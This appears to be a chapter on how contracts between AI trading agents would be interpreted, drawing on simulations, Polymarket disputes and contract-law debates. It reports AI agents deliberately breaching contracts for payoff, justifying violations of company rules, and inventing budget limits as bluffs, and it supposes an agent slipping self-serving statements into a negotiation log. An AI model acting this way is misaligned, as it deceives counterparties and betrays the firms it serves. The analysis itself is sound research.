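For the performance stage, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts of their own. Each contract runs for 11 weeks, with six payments and five deliveries in alternating weeks. It sets every price, quantity and payment, and defines what counts as a shortfall and which shortfalls are violations. The contracts vary in how hard they are to keep and which contingency clauses they contain.

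Each model then played the customer or the caterer against a program with a fixed strategy. One program kept the contract for as long as the other side did, another kept it whatever happened, and a third never paid or delivered anything. The 4,860 games in total included some between two programs. The models' only instruction was to maximise their own payoff.

Against the program that kept its word unless the other side broke theirs, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games:

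| Model | Games in which it breached first as customer | Games in which it breached first as caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid on time until the caterer had delivered everything, then withheld the last payment. This explains how it could breach in 90% of games yet comply in about 83% of the weeks when a payment was due, since making five of six payments is 83% compliance. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients. It then stopped because it judged that losing those payments would cost less than cooking.

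The difficulty of the contracts doesn't explain these results. In the uncertain environments, the models' breach rates stayed similar as the chance of being able to comply rose from 55% to 95%. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified each first breach from the agent's reasoning and actions, and labelled 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' as deliberate. It attributed most of the caterers' other breaches to poor planning, such as running out of ingredients. It attributed only 6% of the customers' breaches and 9% of the caterers' to misreading the terms. These labels come from a single pass by one model, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches as customer had no usable reasoning to classify.

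The results therefore provide a great deal of evidence about whether agents keep promises but almost none about ambiguity, because each contract had one fixed meaning that software could check. A study of ambiguous terms would have to leave the meaning open and let the agents argue about it.

Models can also break clear rules and admit it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested purchasing agents whose company required certified vendors. Agents that broke the requirement weighed it against the money they could save and openly justified the violation. The other side has little to prove in such a case, but if an agent claims that it complied under another reading, the other side has to argue about what the words mean.

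Simple instructions considerably reduced breaches in ContractSim. Sajja and colleagues told some agents to avoid breaking the contract first, and told others that a violation could cost them future business with the same partner. Rates of first breach fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The agents also earned less, and caterers given both instructions earned much less than the program designed to comply. The promise of future business was only a sentence in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how agents respond to real repeated trade.

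Sajja and colleagues also worked out when repeated trade makes compliance worthwhile. Let R be what a party earns in one season if both sides comply, T what it earns by breaching while the other complies, and P what it earns if both breach. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on next season relative to this one. If one breach ends all cooperation, complying pays whenever

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

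For example, suppose the fruit buyer gains $20,000 a season when both sides comply, could gain $23,000 in one season by withholding $3,000, and gains nothing once the relationship collapses. The threshold is 3,000 / 23,000, or about 0.13, so the buyer should pay in full if it values next season at least 13% as much as this one.

This result assumes that both parties can tell with certainty whether a breach has occurred, which they can't do when a term is ambiguous. If the buyer stops paying because of frozen crates, each side may regard the other as the first to break the deal. The models in ContractSim answered a breach with one of their own in at least 89.5% of the games where the other side had breached first. That response protects an agent from cheats, but when a term is ambiguous, it could end a profitable relationship even though neither side meant to cheat.

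### Disputes on a prediction market

Polymarket, a prediction market, has a large record of disputes over terms written in plain language. Its users trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. As *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes, each market has a written rule that defines what counts as the event and often specifies which sources are used to decide whether it happened.

Polymarket uses a system called UMA to apply the rule. After the event, anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a deposit. The proposal stands if nobody challenges it within a set period, usually between two hours and two days. A challenge can send the question to holders of UMA's digital tokens. They submit hidden votes and reveal them afterwards, and those with more tokens at stake have more influence. The vote takes two to four days, and holders who voted for the wrong outcome lose some of their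 tokens. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), users challenge about 1.5% of proposals.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, collected 140,582 markets and found 558 with at least one dispute, of which 259 had reached a final outcome. Five models with web access then tried to reproduce those outcomes, with instructions to use only information from before the decision. DeepSeek V3.1 matched 232 of the 259 (89.6%), and the weakest model matched 71.4%.

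A match with the final outcome doesn't prove that the model interpreted the rule correctly, since the token holders may have been wrong. Some outcomes may not have come from a vote, because Wen and colleagues give "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved" as a typical history, which suggests that a second proposal sometimes went unchallenged and settled the matter.

In their other experiment, Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules and dates of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, and asked which would end in a dispute. Guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time, DeepSeek V3.1 54%, Qwen Max 47% and GPT-4o 40%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes came mainly from changing facts, conflicting reports and slow official confirmation, and that the clarity of the rules was not decisive.

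The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Wen and colleagues measured whether models could forecast disputes from the text, not how clear each rule was, and a model might misjudge which unclear words will cause trouble. GPT-4o's result even suggests that the text contained some information about disputes, because its score of 40% on 1,098 markets is too far below half to be chance. Only 36% of the markets it flagged had been disputed, so whatever it treated as a warning sign was more common in undisputed markets.

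Unclear wording causes a dispute only if something happens that the wording doesn't clearly cover, and nobody can tell from the rule alone whether that will happen. One Polymarket rule asked whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers that some traders considered a suit and others did not. If he had worn only military fatigues, the vagueness of "suit" wouldn't have mattered. The market had attracted more than $200 million in trades, and the final answer of "No" led to accusations that a few large token holders had controlled the result.

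A similar dispute arose a year later over whether an interim agreement satisfied a rule that required a "permanent" peace deal (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). In both cases the facts were public, and traders disagreed about whether a word covered them. These two famous cases don't establish how common such disputes are, but they show that facts and wording can together cause one.

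Wording should matter more in contracts between agents than in these markets. Most traders cannot influence whether a peace deal is permanent or what a president wears, but a supplier chooses what to deliver, and it can choose something cheap that falls just inside a reading it can defend. The facts are also often simpler, since two agents with the same delivery log have no conflicting news reports to reconcile. However, a market with thousands of traders has many potential challengers, while a contract usually has only one, who may prefer to keep a good supplier. Polymarket's low dispute rate therefore can't be used to predict the rate for contracts.

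### When the parties fail to settle

Most disputes don't need a ruling, because the parties can agree on a payment instead. Economists have a standard way to work out when the parties will fail to agree. Suppose the buyer claims S = $3,000 for the frozen crates. Let q_b be the buyer's estimate of the chance that the buyer would win, and q_s the supplier's estimate of the same chance. Getting a ruling would cost the buyer c_b and the supplier c_s.

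The buyer expects to gain q_b·S − c_b from a ruling, so it won't settle for less. The supplier expects a ruling to cost it q_s·S + c_s, so it won't pay more than that to settle. No payment satisfies both of them when the buyer's minimum exceeds the supplier's maximum, which happens when

(q_b − q_s)·S > c_b + c_s.

The left side is the difference between the amounts the buyer and supplier expect a ruling to award, and the right side is what they would save by settling. If the buyer puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and the supplier puts the buyer's chance at 0.3, the difference is 0.4 × $3,000 = $1,200. Whether they settle then depends on the price of a ruling.

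| Cost of a ruling to each side | Least the buyer will accept | Most the supplier will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $100 | $2,900 | they can settle |
| $50 | $2,050 | $950 | they need a ruling |

If lawyers cost each side $2,000, the combined $4,000 exceeds the whole stake, so settling would always be cheaper, however much the parties disagreed. If a judge model costs each side $50, they would seek a ruling whenever their estimates of the claimant's chance of winning differed by more than about 3.3 percentage points. Cheap adjudication can therefore increase the number of cases that an interpreter has to decide.

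A cheap ruling also makes small claims worth bringing. A buyer that thinks it has a 50% chance of winning expects to recover $1,500, which doesn't justify spending $2,000 on the claim. A supplier that knows this can ignore the claim. If a ruling costs $50, the buyer would go ahead, so the supplier has to respond. If the supplier also puts the chance at 50%, the two can settle for anything between $1,450 and $1,550. The buyer then benefits from the cheap ruling being available, even though neither side requested one.

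Clear breaches should seldom reach a ruling. If a catering contract fixes the amount and date of the last payment and the customer withholds it, both sides should expect the caterer to win, so the customer is better off paying than spending $50 on a dispute it expects to lose. When the dispute is over a term like "reasonable substitutions", each side has an arguable reading and can honestly expect to win. Interpreters may therefore see mostly disputes over unclear terms, even if most breaches are of clear ones.

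The calculation assumes that both sides care only about the expected sum of money and pay their own costs. It also takes their estimates as given, and language models may overestimate their chances of winning. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates on policy questions between pairs drawn from ten models. After each of three speeches, the models privately estimated their own chance of winning. These estimates should average about 50%, but they averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with an estimate of at least 75%.

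If the fruit agents were as confident as the debating models, the buyer would put its own chance of winning at 72.9%, and the supplier would put the buyer's chance at 27.1%. With $3,000 at stake, their expectations would differ by about $1,370. After three rounds of argument, the gap would grow to about $2,000, so negotiation could make a settlement harder to reach. Prasad and Nguyen also told some models, which were debating copies of themselves, that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. Their estimates averaged 50% at first but still rose to 57.1%. If both fruit agents were overconfident by that much, their expectations would differ by about $425, more than four times the combined cost of a ruling at $50 per side.

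The models dated from 2025 or earlier and were arguing about public policy with no money at stake, so the figures may not apply to current agents in a contract dispute. In an earlier study, college debaters gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average, which suggests that people have the same problem.

The parties don't necessarily spend more when there are more rulings. If 40 of 100 disputes went to a judge model at $50 a side, the rulings would cost $4,000 in total, the same as one ruling at $2,000 a side.

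## Reading the text alone or reading it in context

In the fruit agents' case, the written agreement promises "fresh strawberries" with "reasonable substitutions". Suppose the supplier's agent also produces last year's invoices, which show that the buyer accepted frozen crates, and the buyer's agent produces a message it sent before signing: "Our customers don't want frozen fruit." Before deciding who is right, the interpreter has to decide whether to consider this outside material, which lawyers call extrinsic evidence. Textualism is the view that the interpreter should decide from the written agreement and little else. Contextualism is the view that the interpreter should also weigh negotiations, past dealings and trade custom.

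The two methods differ mainly in when a judge looks at extrinsic evidence. As Silverstein (2019) explains in *Contract Interpretation Enforcement Costs*, American courts first ask whether the wording is reasonably open to more than one meaning. A textualist court answers from the document alone, and if it finds one plain meaning, it applies that meaning. A contextualist court looks at the extrinsic evidence before it answers. Under either method, a court will consider extrinsic evidence once it has found the wording ambiguous.

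The choice therefore matters most for words that look clear. Schwartz and Scott (2003) cite two cases about quantities. In Columbia Nitrogen v. Royster, the contract set a minimum of 31,000 tons a year and the buyer took less. The court let the buyer offer evidence that its trade treated such minimums as projections. In Southern Concrete v. Mableton, a buyer had agreed to take about 70,000 cubic yards of concrete and took about 12,500. That buyer made a similar argument and lost. *Contract Interpretation Redux* (Schwartz and Scott, 2010) classifies 38 American states as textualist, with New York the leading example, and nine as contextualist, including California.

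### Adding up the costs

Textualists defend their method largely on grounds of cost. Richard Posner, an American judge and economist of law, put the relevant costs into one equation in *The Law and Economics of Contract Interpretation* (2005):

C = x + p(x)[y + z + e(x, y, z)]

C is the total cost of making a contract and settling what it means. The parties spend x on negotiating and drafting. The probability that they end up in court is p(x), which falls as they draft more carefully. If they go to court, they spend y on the lawsuit, the court spends z on hearing it, and mistakes in the ruling cost e. The cost of mistakes should fall as x, y or z rises.

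Suppose the fruit firms spend $400 on drafting and have a 5% chance of a lawsuit in a season. The other figures are also invented.

| | Text alone | Text and context |
|---|---|---|
| Parties' legal costs (y) | $4,000 | $7,000 |
| Court's costs (z) | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of mistakes (e) | $1,000 | $200 |
| Total if there is a lawsuit | $6,000 | $9,200 |
| C | $400 + 0.05 × $6,000 = $700 | $400 + 0.05 × $9,200 = $860 |

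Reading only the text is $160 cheaper here, but it would lose that advantage if mistakes under that method cost more than $4,200 instead of $1,000. With text-only rulings, spending an extra $100 on better drafting would also save money if it cut the chance of a lawsuit from 5% to below about 3.3%.

The better method under the equation depends on the values used. Cohen likewise concludes that the choice depends on drafting costs, the likelihood of court error and the risk of opportunism.

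### The argument for the text

Schwartz and Scott argue that when both parties are firms, most mistakes by courts hardly matter. They assume that firms maximise expected profit and are therefore risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average outcome and not how widely outcomes vary. Such a firm would be indifferent between a certain $500 and a 50% chance of $1,000. The argument covers corporations with at least five employees, limited partnerships, and professional partnerships such as law firms, but not individuals.

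Schwartz and Scott's next premise is that courts reading only the text will be right on average. Their definition of the text covers the whole contract, an account of what the parties did, a dictionary and the judge's general experience. It leaves out earlier contracts between the parties, their conduct under the current one, what they said in negotiations, documents they wrote before signing, and trade custom. The premise is plausible because firms have good reason to draft until the correct reading is also the most likely ruling, and courts have no general reason to favour buyers or sellers. If s is the profit a buyer would make under the correct reading, its profit after a ruling is s + ε, where ε is an error that averages zero.

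For example, suppose a supermarket has a hundred identical strawberry contracts. In each one, a bad season leads the supplier to send 150 frozen crates a week for ten weeks. Both sides understood "reasonable substitutions" to allow up to 100 frozen crates a week. The supplier therefore owes the supermarket for 50 crates a week at $20, or $10,000 over the ten weeks. A court reading only the text sometimes gets the limit wrong:

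| Frozen crates a week that the court allows | Number of contracts | Award in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (too strict) | 25 | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| 100 (correct) | 50 | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| 150 (too lenient) | 25 | $0 | $0 |

The supermarket receives $1 million in all, the same as if the court had read the context and been right every time. But at the costs assumed above, reading the context would have added $3,000 to the parties' legal bills in each case, or $300,000 in total. A firm that cares only about the average outcome would therefore prefer that the court read the text alone.

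Schwartz and Scott conclude that courts should read only the text by default and let the parties opt out, because the parties know their own costs better than a court does. A short instruction such as "Use custom" would let in more evidence. Schwartz and Scott later complained that critics ignored the opt-out and treated them as wanting to force textualism on everybody. In their view, contextualist courts restrict freedom more, because a firm in California cannot reliably keep extrinsic evidence out, even with a contract term that excludes it.

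The averaging argument weakens when a small mistake has a large effect. Under an American rule for the sale of goods, a buyer can reject a delivery that falls short in any respect. A supplier that has complied then loses from a mistake that is slightly too strict, but gains nothing from one that is too lenient, because it can't collect more than the price. Schwartz and Scott write its expected payment as

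E = βk + (1 − β)(⅔k + ⅓r)

where k is the price, r is what the supplier can get by renegotiating after a rejection, and β is the probability that the court is sure to find the correct standard. Otherwise the court is equally likely to choose a standard that is too low, correct or too high, and the supplier gets the full price in two of those three cases.

Suppose a supplier makes a single delivery of strawberries priced at $10,000 and could get $7,000 for them if the buyer rejected them. The supplier expects $9,400 if β is 0.4 and $9,900 if context raises β to 0.9. Context is therefore worth $500 to this supplier, which would justify showing the court a signed memorandum but not spending another $3,000 on litigation. Schwartz and Scott add that the parties can change the remedy instead. If the buyer may only deduct money for unacceptable crates, small mistakes again have small effects.

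### Firms that cannot afford an unlucky ruling

A grower with one contract can't count on rulings averaging out, as a supermarket with a hundred contracts can. Schwartz and Scott accept that a firm may want a contract read in context when its survival depends on that contract, or when the contract is new and the firm expects to use it widely. They call these "bet the ranch" contracts and consider them unusual.

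Bayern (2016), in *Contract Meta-Interpretation*, doubts that firms are risk-neutral. Many firms fail, and a single contract often matters a great deal to a small one. The people who run firms may also be cautious themselves. New York law lets directors weigh the interests of employees, customers and the community, so even their legal duty isn't simply to maximise profit. On Bayern's account, the argument that risk-neutral firms prefer textualism shows only that parties accept it for contracts that don't matter much to them.

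Another part of Schwartz and Scott's own article supports this objection. They ask why a firm would fix a price in advance when it could buy later on the open market. In their example, the future price is equally likely to be $80, $100 or $120, the buyer values the goods at $120, and a contract at $100 costs $2 to write. The buyer gains $20 on average by waiting and $18 by signing the contract. A risk-neutral buyer would therefore wait, unless paying $120 could leave it short of money for rent or interest and the resulting disruption would cost more than $6.

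The strawberry market has many buyers and sellers and a volatile price, so this model should fit it well. It implies that firms sign fixed-price strawberry contracts mainly because they worry about bad outcomes. These firms might also pay to avoid a badly mistaken ruling, which would make Schwartz and Scott's exception fairly common in such markets.

### Whether mistakes cancel out

Bayern also questions the premise that courts are right on average. Courts' mistakes don't necessarily average zero just because nobody has a reason to expect them to go in one direction. Suppose a court will pick a whole number, and nobody has any reason to think it will be above 50 rather than below. The average need not be 50, because people may also have no reason to think the number will be above 60 rather than below.

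Schwartz and Scott reply that the parties control the wording and will write it so that the correct reading is the most likely one, with mistakes spread evenly on either side. Bayern then asks why a court would choose any other reading if everyone knows which one is at the centre. Two risk-neutral firms that both expected an award of $10,000 would also have good reason to settle.

When firms litigate instead of settling, they presumably disagree about what the court will do. Bayern suggested that reading contracts in context would reduce litigation by irrationally optimistic parties, since more predictable rulings leave less to be optimistic about. Schwartz and Scott reply that they don't model such firms. Their analysis is therefore incomplete if language models negotiate the settlements, because the models in Prasad and Nguyen's debates were far too confident of winning.

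The premise also suits vague terms better than ambiguous ones. When a vague term limits the number of frozen crates, a court can set the limit too high or too low, so its mistakes can offset each other. But the question of whether "fresh" excludes frozen fruit altogether has only two answers. If it does, and the supplier owes $30,000 for ten weeks of frozen crates, a court that is right 80% of the time will award $24,000 on average, because every mistake lowers the award. Such mistakes cancel out only for a firm that also wins some cases it should have lost. Schwartz and Scott partly avoid this problem by accepting that textualist courts consider extrinsic evidence when a term is genuinely ambiguous.

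A party might also be tempted to cheat in the hope that the court will mistakenly rule leniently. Schwartz and Scott answer this concern with the example of a building contract. The promised building is worth 120 to the buyer, costs 80 to build and has a price of 100. The court identifies the promised standard correctly 55% of the time, sets it too low 22.5% of the time and sets it too high 22.5% of the time.

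A builder who complies earns 20 unless the court sets the standard too high, in which case the builder loses 20. The expected profit is 0.775 × 20 − 0.225 × 20 = 11. A builder who spends only 40 on a worse building earns 60 if the court sets the standard too low and otherwise loses 20, for an expected profit of 0.225 × 60 − 0.775 × 20 = −2. Complying is therefore better, even though the court is wrong almost half the time.

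This result depends on how often the court is too lenient. If the chance of an overly lenient ruling rose from 22.5% to about 39% and the chance of an overly strict one stayed the same, the builder would do as well by cheating as by complying. The calculation also assumes that the builder can't predict which mistake the court will make.

### Private meanings

A word can have a plain meaning to outsiders and a different plain meaning to the parties. Schwartz and Scott give the example of a man who left his wife without divorcing her and lived with another woman. He later made a contract that would give part of his estate to his "wife", and both parties meant the second woman. A court reading only the text would have given the money to the wife he had left.

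Schwartz and Scott argue that courts should nevertheless assume a contract uses ordinary language unless it states otherwise. A party that regrets a deal can easily invent a private meaning that favors it, because there are countless possible private languages and only one ordinary one. Parties who really use trade terms can say so in a sentence. For example, two rabbit dealers for whom "thousand" means 1,200 could write that quantities follow the custom of the rabbit trade.

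Critics object that words have no meaning without context, and some accuse Schwartz and Scott of wanting judges to read single words with a dictionary. Schwartz and Scott deny this and agree that a judge needs some context. If a chemical company orders "a structure", for example, the judge must know something about its business to see that a garden gazebo won't do. But they argue that the contract, the court papers and common knowledge usually supply enough context, and that the parties can add more by describing the deal's purpose in the contract.

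This works if the parties realise what a stranger might misunderstand. People in a trade often don't notice that their vocabulary is unusual, so they may not think to add the sentence that would protect them. The official comments to the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other transactions that American states have adopted, reflect this view. They tell courts to assume that the parties took trade custom for granted unless the contract carefully excludes it.

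### Evidence on costs and preferences

If contextualism makes disputes more common or longer, litigation should increase when a state adopts it. Silverstein tested this in Arizona, California, Colorado, New Jersey and Washington, which all switched from textualism to contextualism. For each state, he compared ten years before the switch with ten years after it, leaving a gap for the courts to adjust. He counted published opinions that a legal database had tagged as concerning interpretation and divided them by all its tagged contract opinions to control for changes in contract litigation in general.

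He used three searches of different breadth, with and without federal cases, and combined the states either by number of cases or with equal weight. None of the twelve resulting measures showed a statistically significant difference. In state courts, the narrowest search found that interpretation cases rose from 30.7% of contract cases to 37.4%, while the broadest found a fall from 50.2% to 48.1%. *Using the West Key Number System as a Data Collection and Coding* (Silverstein, 2016), an earlier comparison of textualist and contextualist states, found no significant difference on thirteen of fourteen measures and more litigation under textualism on the other.

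These results make it less likely that the choice of method has a very large effect on the amount of litigation, but they don't establish that the two methods cost the same. The 2019 study covered only five states, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Published opinions are an unrepresentative sample of lawsuits, the database's tags miss many relevant cases, and courts in most states mix the two methods. Firms may also have written their contracts differently after the law changed. Silverstein himself calls the two studies "only weak evidence against textualism".

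He also counted opinions rather than litigation costs. Schwartz and Scott worry that contextualism turns disputes that a judge could settle on the documents into full trials, often with juries. A quick ruling and a long trial can each produce one published opinion, so his data might not show a large difference in cost per case.

Bayern argues that the possible savings are small. He estimates that a typical American contract case costs $70,000 to $100,000 if it goes to trial. State courts decided 8,917 contract cases in 2005, so the total cost was below $900 million, a tiny fraction of the economy. But this total leaves out claims too small to justify a trial, such as the ten-week strawberry dispute, which is worth at most $30,000. The cost of a trial can leave a small firm with no remedy for such a claim, even if the total is minor for the economy as a whole.

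The evidence is mixed on whether firms prefer courts to read the text alone or in context. Schwartz and Scott cite a study of 2,865 contracts involving public companies, in which 46% chose the law of textualist New York and less than 8% chose that of contextualist California. Bayern replies that New York is a commercial centre with specialised business courts, so firms may choose its law for other reasons. In contracts that settled lawsuits, the parties chose California about as often as New York.

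The wording of the contracts is better evidence. Firms very often include a merger clause, under which the written contract replaces everything the parties said before. Schwartz and Scott quote one from a 2005 fruit purchase contract of the juice company Cargill. It also provides that the parties' conduct will not create duties missing from the text. Under such a clause, a buyer could accept frozen crates once as a favour without having to accept them again. Firms that write these clauses evidently want to limit the evidence a court can consider, but a court can't infer from this what firms without such a clause wanted.

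A court can also take a middle course between reading only the text and holding a full trial. It can ask which reading would make commercial sense for both sides, then hear evidence only on facts that would change the answer. Posner, for example, favoured resolving many disputes with commercial common sense instead of testimony. In the strawberry case, reading the buyer's one message about frozen fruit would take a minute, while calling ten witnesses on the customs of the berry trade could take days, a difference that is lost when averaging across whole categories of evidence.

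### Choosing the method

Bayern agrees with Schwartz and Scott that courts should usually follow the parties' preferred method of interpretation, but disagrees about how a court should identify it. Schwartz and Scott would have the court presume textualism unless the contract contains other instructions. Bayern would have it use all the available evidence to find out which method the parties wanted, or which one reasonable parties in their position would have wanted. If that method is textualism, the court would then ignore the context when it interprets the disputed term.

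Bayern's proposal follows the parties' wishes more closely, but it loses some of the savings that make textualism attractive. Two firms that want to avoid arguing about their emails might still have to argue about them to prove that they wanted to be held to the text alone. A clear merger clause could shorten that argument.

Scott has since moved away from a single rule and, as Bayern notes, has argued together with Ronald Gilson and Charles Sabel that contract law doesn't need one method for every contract. It seems sensible to read a standard produce order that a firm repeats a thousand times from its text, and to read a research partnership whose goals change every few months partly from how the partners worked together.

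### Cheap words and cheap reading

These writers were discussing firms run by people, so applying their arguments to AI agents is inference. The cost premise changes most. Suppose the fruit agents draft their contract for $4, each pays $50 for a ruling by a judge model, and reading the negotiations and invoices adds another $50 in total. If the chance of a dispute stays at 5% and mistakes cost the same as before, Posner's equation gives

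Text alone: $4 + 0.05 × ($100 + $1,000) = $59

Text and context: $4 + 0.05 × ($150 + $200) = $21.50

The court's cost z is zero because the parties pay for the judge model. Reading the agreement in context was the more expensive choice with human lawyers, but it is now the cheaper one. The supplier with the single delivery would also want it, because evidence worth $500 to that supplier now costs $50. This fits Schwartz and Scott's theory, in which firms prefer the bare text "unless it would be costless to widen the base".

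However, the ease of drafting with language models partly favours reading the text alone. Schwartz and Scott expect parties to add background to a contract until the next detail costs more to write than it is worth. Language models can add much more detail before they reach that point. The fruit agents could define "fresh", state why the buyer needs the berries and attach the messages they both consider important. A judge model would then have less reason to look beyond the contract.

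Agents may still leave such details out, as they did with contingency clauses in Sajja and colleagues' simulation. Drafters also have to foresee which details will matter, whereas a log records the whole negotiation. Making reading easier therefore probably helps contextualism more than making drafting easier helps textualism.

Agents can also choose the method themselves by stating in the agreement whether the log counts toward its interpretation. The default would then matter only when agents forget to do this.

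### A complete log and no history

When people negotiate by phone or over lunch, a court has to rely on what they remember or claim to remember. Two agents that communicate only in writing leave a complete, dated record of everything except their private reasoning, which the other side never saw. Neither can later invent a conversation. This record is better evidence than most courts get, and the judge model in Wyse and colleagues' board game already treats the whole conversation as the agreement.

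Agents that expect a judge to read the log will write with the judge in mind. The supplier's agent could put "as usual, frozen fruit counts as an equivalent" in the middle of a long message about pallet sizes. If the buyer's agent doesn't object, the supplier can cite that line when a frost leaves it short of fresh fruit. A dishonest agent could even plant two statements that support opposite readings and later cite whichever is more profitable.

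Both agents would have to check every message for such statements and reject them. Each extra message takes almost no effort to write, so the log could grow until reading and contesting it took substantial effort. Schwartz and Scott's reasons for excluding negotiations apply here too. Parties drop tentative understandings before they sign, and negotiators sometimes misstate what their principals will accept. A merger clause protects against both, but it also excludes the buyer's honest message about frozen fruit. The agents could instead agree that a statement in the log counts only if the other side expressly accepted it. That would exclude the remark about pallets but keep the buyer's message if the supplier's agent had replied "understood, no frozen".

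The context outside the log may be missing. Two agents dealing for the first time have no earlier contracts or invoices to consult, and agents have had little time to develop customs of their own. A judge model could borrow the customs of human fruit traders, but it would need a reason to hold both principals to them, just as the court in *Frigaliment* needed a reason to hold a newcomer to the trade's customs. For a first deal, contextualism therefore mostly means reading the log, the part of the context that agents can most easily manipulate.

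A history does build up once deliveries begin. If the buyer's agent accepts frozen crates in March, the supplier can cite this in May as evidence that the contract allows them. The evidence is weaker than it would be with a human buyer, because a model's reading of the contract can vary. Agents could also become less generous. If a favour could later be used as evidence, the buyer's agent would have a reason to refuse the crates in March, unless the contract had a clause like Cargill's.

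### One judge for a hundred contracts

Mistakes seem less likely to average out for agents. The supermarket's hundred rulings came from courts that erred independently, so its total would usually have fallen within about $140,000 of the correct $1 million. If one judge model reads the same sentence in all hundred contracts, it may well make the same mistake every time. The supermarket would then receive $2 million, $1 million or nothing. The average is still $1 million, but the risk is far greater, because a hundred bad rulings might bankrupt a firm that could ignore one.

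A party may also be able to consult the same model in advance. The supplier's agent could describe a delivery of 150 frozen crates, see whether the model accepts it, and then decide what to send. This removes the uncertainty that led the builder to keep the promise in Schwartz and Scott's example. A builder who knew that the court would set the standard too low would earn 60 by putting up the worse building and only 20 by keeping the promise.

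## Whose understanding counts when models agreed the terms

Textualists and contextualists disagree about which evidence an interpreter should consider, but both usually want to find out what the parties meant. In the strawberry deal, one manager told an agent to buy fruit, another told an agent to sell it, and the two language models chose the wording. Nobody at either firm read or considered the words "reasonable substitutions" before the agents agreed to them, and the models may not mean anything by the words they use.

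### A farm sold as a joke

The objective theory of contract holds people to what a reasonable person would take their words and conduct to mean, whatever they privately intended. The standard American example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia. In December 1952, after he and W. O. Lucy had been drinking, A. H. Zehmer wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he and his wife would sell Lucy a farm for $50,000, and both Zehmers signed it. Zehmer later testified that he had been bluffing to make Lucy admit he didn't have the money, and that he had whispered to his wife that it was a joke.

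The court held that Lucy was entitled to the farm. The men had discussed the sale for at least forty minutes, Zehmer had rewritten the document so that his wife could sign it too, and the document included a provision about the title. A reasonable person would have taken all this seriously, so it did not matter whether Zehmer was secretly joking.

What the parties actually thought still mattered in two ways. First, the judges found that Lucy believed the deal was serious and had good reason to. Hoffman (2026), in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, treats that belief as part of the test, so a buyer who privately thinks the seller is joking cannot enforce the deal. The judges believed Lucy, so they never had to decide such a case. Second, they said that if words have only one reasonable meaning, a party's undisclosed intention is irrelevant unless the other side knows about it. That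 rule doesn't settle a term with two reasonable meanings, such as "reasonable substitutions".

Lawyers also disagree about why appearances count. Cohen's *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault* distinguishes four versions of the objective theory. In the traditional version, a party's words and conduct determine its contractual intent, while in the evidentiary version they are the best available proof of what it intended. The two usually give the same answer for people, but they can give different answers when the words come from a machine.

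### Words without minds

In *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, Toomey (2026) uses language models to argue for the evidentiary version. A zombie, in philosophy, is a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner life. Suppose one model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepts. An onlooker would see a contract, so under the traditional theory, taken literally, a court would enforce it. Toomey thinks this result is absurd and concludes that the traditional theory must be wrong.

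Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* describes a two-step argument. First, words may need a speaker to mean anything. If clouds happened to form a sentence, nobody would have said it, and a model's output may be no different. Second, even if the output has a literal meaning, the reasons for enforcing contracts all concern beings with mental states. Enforcement respects people's choices and protects those who rely on promises, but a model on its own has no plans that a broken promise could upset.

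This is a good argument against enforcing an exchange between two models that act for nobody. It is weaker for the strawberry deal, where two firms with money and plans deployed the agents. Toomey accepts that people can agree to be bound by a model's output, in which case a court enforces the people's agreement. Hoffman doubts that real deals will fit this pattern neatly, because a principal often authorises an agent without knowing about the particular deal. But a supplier that has shipped fruit has relied on the deal. If firms could escape a deal by blaming their agents, they would also have a reason to deploy them carelessly. Air Canada made a similar argument, that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own promise of a refund, but a Canadian tribunal rejected it and held the airline liable.

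Toomey's point about meaning still holds despite these replies. If two people decided to treat a sentence in the clouds as their contract, they would give it a meaning by reading and accepting it. The fruit firms agreed in advance to be bound by their agents' sentence without reading it, so neither gave "reasonable substitutions" a meaning that a court could discover by asking them.

### Intent as a legal tool

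In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that contract law never needed a mind behind the words. They regard intent as a tool for assigning responsibility. Courts attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds, and in *Lucy v. Zehmer* the court held Zehmer to a sale he said he never intended. The useful question is therefore when the law should treat an agent's words as its principal's. Gervais and Nay think it usually should, because a firm that gives an agent broad discretion accepts the risk that the agent will use it badly. The firm is also often better placed than its trading partner to know the agent's limits.

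In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which Hoffman notes that 49 states have adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine.

Gervais and Nay also ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence. One agent had instructions to minimise cost and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Every negotiation ended in agreement, and the agents produced terms their instructions hadn't mentioned. They consistently bluffed, inventing budget limits and cost constraints without being told to.

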